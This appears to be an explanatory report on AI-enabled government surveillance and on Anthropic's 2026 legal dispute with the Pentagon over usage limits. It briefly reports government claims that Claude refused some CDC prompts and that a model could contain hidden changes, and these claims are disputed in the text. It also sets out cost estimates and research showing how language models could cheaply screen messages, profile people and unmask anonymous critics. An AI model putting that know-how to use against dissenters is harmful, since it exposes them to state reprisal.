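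The legal position is unsettled too. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) explains that federal law requires agencies running a "matching program" to have a written agreement with each other and to give people a chance to check their data before the government acts against them. There is no public record of either for ELITE, but it is unclear whether the tool legally counts as a matching program.

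ICE and Palantir have declined to disclose how many people ImmigrationOS tracks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Palantir said it does not track US citizens who are relatives of undocumented immigrants. The ELITE tool may soon hold data on many other citizens. *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel's Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) quotes a July 2026 internal report that described voter data from six states as "pending Palantir entry" into ELITE. ICE had also received 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department, though the documents don't show that these were bound for ELITE. Court filings claim that ICE has stored dossiers in ELITE on people who observe its operations.

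Palantir says that it hosts ELITE but does not control or retain the data. Knutson thinks the July report suggests otherwise, reading it to mean that ICE was waiting for the company to enter the voter records. The wording could also mean that someone at ICE was going to load them into Palantir's software.

### What it costs to have a model read everything

Agencies can store far more calls than people can listen to. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 70,000 years to get through 140 million hours of recordings. Agencies have therefore always needed a way to choose which communications to examine. The NSA's computers picked out telegrams that contained particular names, and Unit 8200 built a system called "noisy message" that rates the danger of Palestinians' text messages.

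Unlike a keyword list, a language model can recognize a subject that nobody names, understand slang in several languages, and condense months of one person's messages into a paragraph. In March 2025, the three outlets behind the Azure investigation had reported that Unit 8200 was training its own language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, though they could not establish whether the army had begun to use it.

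Language models can read messages cheaply. Suppose that a million people each send 50 messages a day, and that each message is 40 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A model would have to read 2 billion tokens a day, which would cost $200 at $0.10 per million tokens. Human readers who spent five seconds on each of the 50 million messages would need about 8,700 eight-hour shifts a day.

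The $0.10 is only an illustration. At the prices OpenAI and Anthropic charged when they launched the following models in 2025, the daily cost would have been:

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost of reading 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $100 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $2,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $10,000 |

These sums leave out several costs. The customer also pays for the instructions the model reads and the text it writes. A message such as "same place at six" means nothing without the ones before it, and a model that reread a person's previous 49 messages each time would process 50 times as much text. That would raise the GPT-5 nano bill to $5,000 a day. The state also has to intercept and store the messages, and pay people to act on the results.

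Speech costs more to process than text because software first has to transcribe it. OpenAI's cheaper transcription model cost about $0.003 a minute at its launch in 2025, so transcribing 140 million hours would cost about $25 million. If an hour of conversation yields 12,000 tokens, GPT-5 nano could then process all the transcripts for about $84,000. An army with its own computers and a freely available transcription model could probably transcribe the speech for much less.

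### False alarms, and when they stop mattering

Language models lower the cost of reading people's data, but that does not make the results reliable. Because attackers are rare, a model that looks for them will mostly flag harmless people, as will a chatbot company's filter for violent users. If ten people in a million are planning an attack, and the model flags 99% of real threats and 1% of everybody else, only about one flagged person in 1,000 is dangerous.

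A second check with the same error rates would cut the number of innocent people flagged from about 10,000 to about 100 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In practice the mistakes would often be related, because a second model may well misclassify the same jokes and song lyrics. Human reviewers could instead spend ten minutes on each file, which would take about 210 shifts. An agency could manage that, but its staff would be reading the private messages of about 10,000 innocent people.

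The arithmetic changes if the state is looking for something common. Suppose that 100,000 of the million people criticize the government and that the error rates stay the same:

| Target | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people planning an attack | About 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 critics of the government | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

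The usual objection to mass screening, that false alarms will overwhelm it, is therefore strong when the targets are terrorists but weak when they are dissenters. A government that mainly wants to frighten its critics may also not mind the 9,000 mistakes.

### Identifying anonymous writers

A government may find a critic's posts without knowing who wrote them. Even before modern language models, software could sometimes identify an author by writing style. In 2012, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues compared anonymous blog posts with 100,000 known blogs, and their software identified the right author about 20% of the time.

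Language models can also identify people from facts they let slip. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities. The researchers removed the obvious identifying details and gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named about two thirds of the users, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

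They also tested whether models could match two sets of anonymous posts by the same person. In the best case, their method found 68% of the matches, with nine in ten of its answers correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

People who link their forum account to their real name are probably less careful than dissidents, so the first test may overstate the danger to the people who most need anonymity. The agent did much worse on redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, identifying only nine of them. If an agency tried to identify 1,000 critics and matched the results of the Hacker News test, it would get about 670 right names and 75 wrong ones, and the wrong names could lead police to people who had not written the posts.

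A model can also infer a writer's personal traits without finding a name. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as age, sex, income and location. GPT-4 guessed that one user lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with the city. Overall, GPT-4's first guess was right for 85% of the traits, and one of its first three was right for 95%. The researchers estimated that people would have taken 240 times as long.

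"Right" means that the model agreed with human readers, who had studied the same comments and could also use a search engine. The researchers did not know the users' actual ages or incomes, and they scored the model only on traits that a person had inferred. The experiment is good evidence that a model can replace a patient human investigator, but weaker evidence that either would be correct about a given user.

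### What Chinese officials asked ChatGPT to do

OpenAI's periodic reports on misuse are a rare source of evidence on people trying to build monitoring tools with a commercial chatbot. In February 2025 the company described a group of accounts, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a program that searched X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to protest about human rights in China. The users claimed that the program's findings went to Chinese embassies and intelligence officers, which OpenAI could not verify. The program seemed to run on other companies' models, including a version of Meta's freely available Llama.

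An October 2025 OpenAI report described requests from accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records. Another wanted planning documents for a tool to scan foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Others asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organized a petition in Mongolia, and it returned only public information. OpenAI banned the accounts and said it had no evidence that anyone had used its models to run the surveillance itself.

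The clearest refusal OpenAI has described concerned propaganda rather than monitoring. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Later that month the same user asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

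These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so it saw only officials who got around that restriction and carelessly described their work to an American company. OpenAI could not detect officials who used a capable Chinese model on their own servers.

### Profiles built from purchased data

A democratic government could buy much of the data that such tools need. In a February 2026 statement during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI can combine this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. To the extent that such surveillance is legal, he said, this is only because the law has not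 caught up with the technology.

The argument extends an older point about practical limits on surveillance. In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a car, Justice Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Police could have followed anyone for a month, but they rarely had the officers to do it. Limited analyst time has protected people in much the same way, by restricting what agencies could learn from combining purchased records.

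That protection is now weak. Suppose an agency holds 10,000 tokens of purchased records on each of about 270 million American adults and wants a 500-token profile of every one. At 2025 launch prices, processing the records and writing the profiles would cost about $190,000 with GPT-5 nano and about $4.7 million with GPT-5. The data would cost far more. For comparison, the FBI's contract for Babel Street licences was worth up to $27 million.

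Poor data limits what this kind of monitoring can reveal. In a 2019 study of 19 data brokers, Nico Neumann and colleagues found that only about 42% of the people in the male audiences they requested were men. A model that combines several such records may write a fluent profile that matches no real person. This is a good reason to doubt that a state could know everything about everyone, but it applies less to location data, because a phone that spends every night at one address gives a fairly reliable clue to its owner. An inaccurate profile can also harm the person it describes, especially if officials never disclose it.

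The role of language models can also be overstated. Police in Xinjiang monitored a whole region with simple rules and a great deal of labour, and the US government says ELITE uses language models only to extract addresses. Ordinary database software can already match phone numbers and home addresses across millions of records. Language models add most when the material is text or speech, so they are more useful for analysing chats and phone calls than most of the data that brokers sell.

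An agency that believes *Chatrie* does not cover data purchases can build profiles before any court says otherwise, which weakens others' reply that the law already protects Americans, especially since that ruling. A developer's refusal to help would not necessarily prevent the profiling either, since the agency could turn to a competitor or run a freely available model on its own computers. The bill on data purchases that the House passed in 2024 would limit this profiling more than any one company can, because it would restrict the data an agency could buy regardless of which model it used.

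## US government pressure on AI developers over surveillance limits

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, the government moved to bar the company from federal work, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day.

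The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote it, had the two sides' emails, the Pentagon's internal memos and sworn statements, and the parties agreed on most of the facts.

### What the contract allowed

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

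Anthropic set looser rules for the military than for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic's usage policy for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic could not enforce those two limits technically. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that monitoring software gave them, and the software could not block anything. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to profile Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a whistleblower or the press. The model could still refuse some requests because of its training, and this became important in court.

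### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

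Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, a point he later repeated about profiles built from purchased data. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

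The surveillance exclusion would have added few restrictions on the Pentagon if the law already prohibited everything it covered. The two sides differed most over monitoring that is intrusive but arguably legal, such as combining records that agencies buy from data brokers.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President make companies give priority to government orders. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude endangered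 national security and the second implied that national security depended on Claude.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and a ban on contractors.

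| Measure | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order | Force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits | Hegseth threatened it but did not issue one |
| Trump's order of February 27 | Stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | Lin found it unlawful |
| Hegseth's contractor ban of February 27 | Stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | The government conceded that no statute authorized it, and Lin found it unlawful |
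| Designation under section 3252 | Exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under section 4713 | Exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, including subcontracts | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Government lawyers replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures on March 26.

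### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued on principle that officials accountable to voters, rather than a company's executives, should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. appeal. AFPI argues that a supplier that can withhold critical technology, or put conditions on it, creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. In its view, an officer in the middle of an operation cannot stop to negotiate over what counts as mass surveillance.

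Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had later questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Government lawyers added that Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. In a memo dated March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat, and that a new version could contain hidden changes. He also complained that the company had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

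Several of these points proved weak. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the operation. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody disputed in the California case that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that future versions posed a danger, although the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it. Michael himself emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, to say that they were "very close" to a new contract.

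The worry about hidden behaviour is more serious, because testing cannot prove how a language model will act in every situation. But the government conceded that Claude posed no greater risk of this than other companies' models. Officials singled out Anthropic because they no longer trusted it. Their distrust is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic accepted the Pentagon could do, but it is much weaker evidence that the company might sabotage its own product.

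### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges under one of them, section 4713, must go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system or product | Sabotage it, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | The same, except that the last item is "otherwise manipulate", plus extracting data |
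| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss any. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

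Lin's finding of First Amendment retaliation has implications beyond this case. The government may stop buying from a critic for legitimate reasons, but it may not punish the criticism. Lin relied on officials' remarks about Anthropic's "arrogance" and its statements to the press, and on the timing of the measures, which came one day after Amodei's public refusal. The measures also covered agencies with no role in national security. Anthropic lost only a few parts of the case, including its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

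In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals judges applied a broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left officials unsure whether Claude would do what they needed.

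Anthropic argued that Congress had only hostile actors in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow something. On that reading, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic had a bad motive. The majority also rejected the constitutional claims, holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that the law allows officials to delay notice in an urgent case.

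Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the statute's wording and history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

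The different wording explains part of the conflict, because a court could find without contradiction that Anthropic is not an "adversary" but is a "person" who controls how a product works. The courts' accounts of motive are harder to reconcile. Lin examined the posts by Trump and Hegseth as government actions in their own right, and those posts contain the strongest evidence of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the formal exclusion, which the refused contract term explains more plausibly.

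Henderson's objection should worry other suppliers, because most software licences restrict use in some way. A defender of the majority could reply that few of those restrictions would stop a military system from working, and that section 4713 also requires the exclusion to be necessary. But the defense secretary decides what is necessary, and the majority deferred considerably to that judgment.

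Foretek reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) that the Pentagon had reaffirmed the designation on June 3. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements supported the opposite reading. The petition was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it, noting that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

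In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. ruling. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal her August decision as well.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts and subcontracts, but contractors can probably still use it for other customers. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, lists assurances that the Justice Department gave Lin on this point. Those assurances concerned section 3252, so they do not settle what the surviving designation covers.

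### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains excerpts from the contract the company agreed to on February 27 for use of its AI on classified systems. OpenAI added wording on March 2 after criticism of the first version.

| Subject | Published wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General use | The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes" | Any legal use that no other clause forbids |
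| Private information | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Monitoring under some constraint |
| Law enforcement | No domestic use except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws permit | The exceptions in those laws |
| Domestic surveillance, added March 2 | The system "shall not be intentionally used" for it against US persons and nationals | Unintended collection, and surveillance of other people |
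| Purchased data, added March 2 | The Pentagon understands the limit to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with purchased personal data | What counts as deliberate |

The March wording on purchased data is the biggest improvement. Under the original clauses, the Pentagon could have argued that it was free to analyze any records it had lawfully bought, which was close to what Amodei feared. The new sentence explicitly names purchased data. If it means what it appears to mean, OpenAI obtained a limit on something current law arguably allows.

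The limit's strength depends partly on its opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws". The Pentagon could argue that the clause therefore forbids only surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI could reply that the sentence on purchased data would then do very little, and that the parties added it "for the avoidance of doubt". OpenAI has the better reading, but a court might never rule on the question, because the Pentagon is the customer and a dispute would probably begin in secret.

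Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, said the original text did not give OpenAI the free-standing right to prohibit lawful uses that Anthropic had under its terms. EFF objected to words such as "intentionally" in the revised version. Intelligence agencies already describe their collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 as "incidental." An official could similarly say that a model searching a foreign dataset full of Americans' messages was not intentionally monitoring Americans.

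Amodei was harsher, calling the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in early March, though he was writing about a competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business. OpenAI replies that it relies on more than the contract for protection. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own safety software, and its cleared staff work with the military. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits.

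This is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement. A classifier could detect repeated requests to build files on named Americans. But it can check only what reaches the model, and a list of phone locations may not show whose phones they are or how the Pentagon got the data. OpenAI could terminate the contract if it found a violation, although it would have to weigh that against what happened to Anthropic.

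OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. That excludes the part of the Pentagon most involved in collecting communications. But the promise does not appear in the contract language that OpenAI published, and a later agreement could have different terms. The promise also does not bind agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the FBI or ICE.

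OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change in the law could not loosen the contract's limits. The published text supports this for weapons, because it cites a Pentagon directive by its date, January 25, 2023. But it cites the surveillance statutes only by name, and lawyers would normally read "applicable laws" to include later amendments.

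OpenAI keeps full control of its safety software and runs the service itself, so it could interrupt the Pentagon's work far more easily than Anthropic could. On the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of "deny", that control might also count as a supply chain risk. The main difference is that the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's control. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

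### What Google and xAI accepted

Press reports in February 2026 said that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. The reports did not describe any exclusion like Anthropic's.

Google's terms appear to fall between xAI's and Anthropic's. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported contract, the parties do not intend the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. A statement of intended use is easier to get around than a ban, especially if the supplier has to loosen its filters when asked.

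The Pentagon therefore had at least three other suppliers by the end of April.

### The export control directive of June 12

On June 12, 2026, a US government export control directive led Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, which also affected its other customers. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreign countries and, in some cases, to foreign citizens inside the United States. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

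The directive had a much broader immediate effect than the surviving Pentagon designation, which was a decision about what the Pentagon would buy. The directive interrupted a service for people and businesses that had no connection to the government.

The directive's motive is disputed. The strongest general argument for controlling access to advanced models is that a foreign intelligence service can use one over the internet without obtaining the underlying software. Anthropic was already familiar with such concerns, having announced a programme in April to deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. But the directive came nine days after the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic, while the company was suing the government in two courts.

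That timing justifies suspicion but does not establish retaliation. Relations with the government were also not uniformly hostile. Amodei had talked with senior White House officials in April about working together on Mythos, and news reports said the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. Lin based her finding about the February and March measures largely on what officials said when they took them, and she did not rule on the June directive.

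### Control over a service and access to its users

None of these measures gave officials any user's chats. The Pentagon wanted to run Claude on data it already had or could obtain elsewhere. The June directive stopped people from using two models but did not transfer their stored conversations to the government. Anthropic's surveillance exclusion also did not protect its users from demands for data, because a company that forbids customers to monitor Americans with its model can still be required to disclose an American's chats under a valid warrant.

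A government that can cut off a company's contracts or customers may find it easier to get its user data. Lawyers deciding whether to fight a secret directive would have to consider what else the government could do to the business. Qwest's former chief executive alleged this kind of retaliation but never proved it. There is no public evidence that US officials linked the measures against Anthropic to any demand for its users' data.
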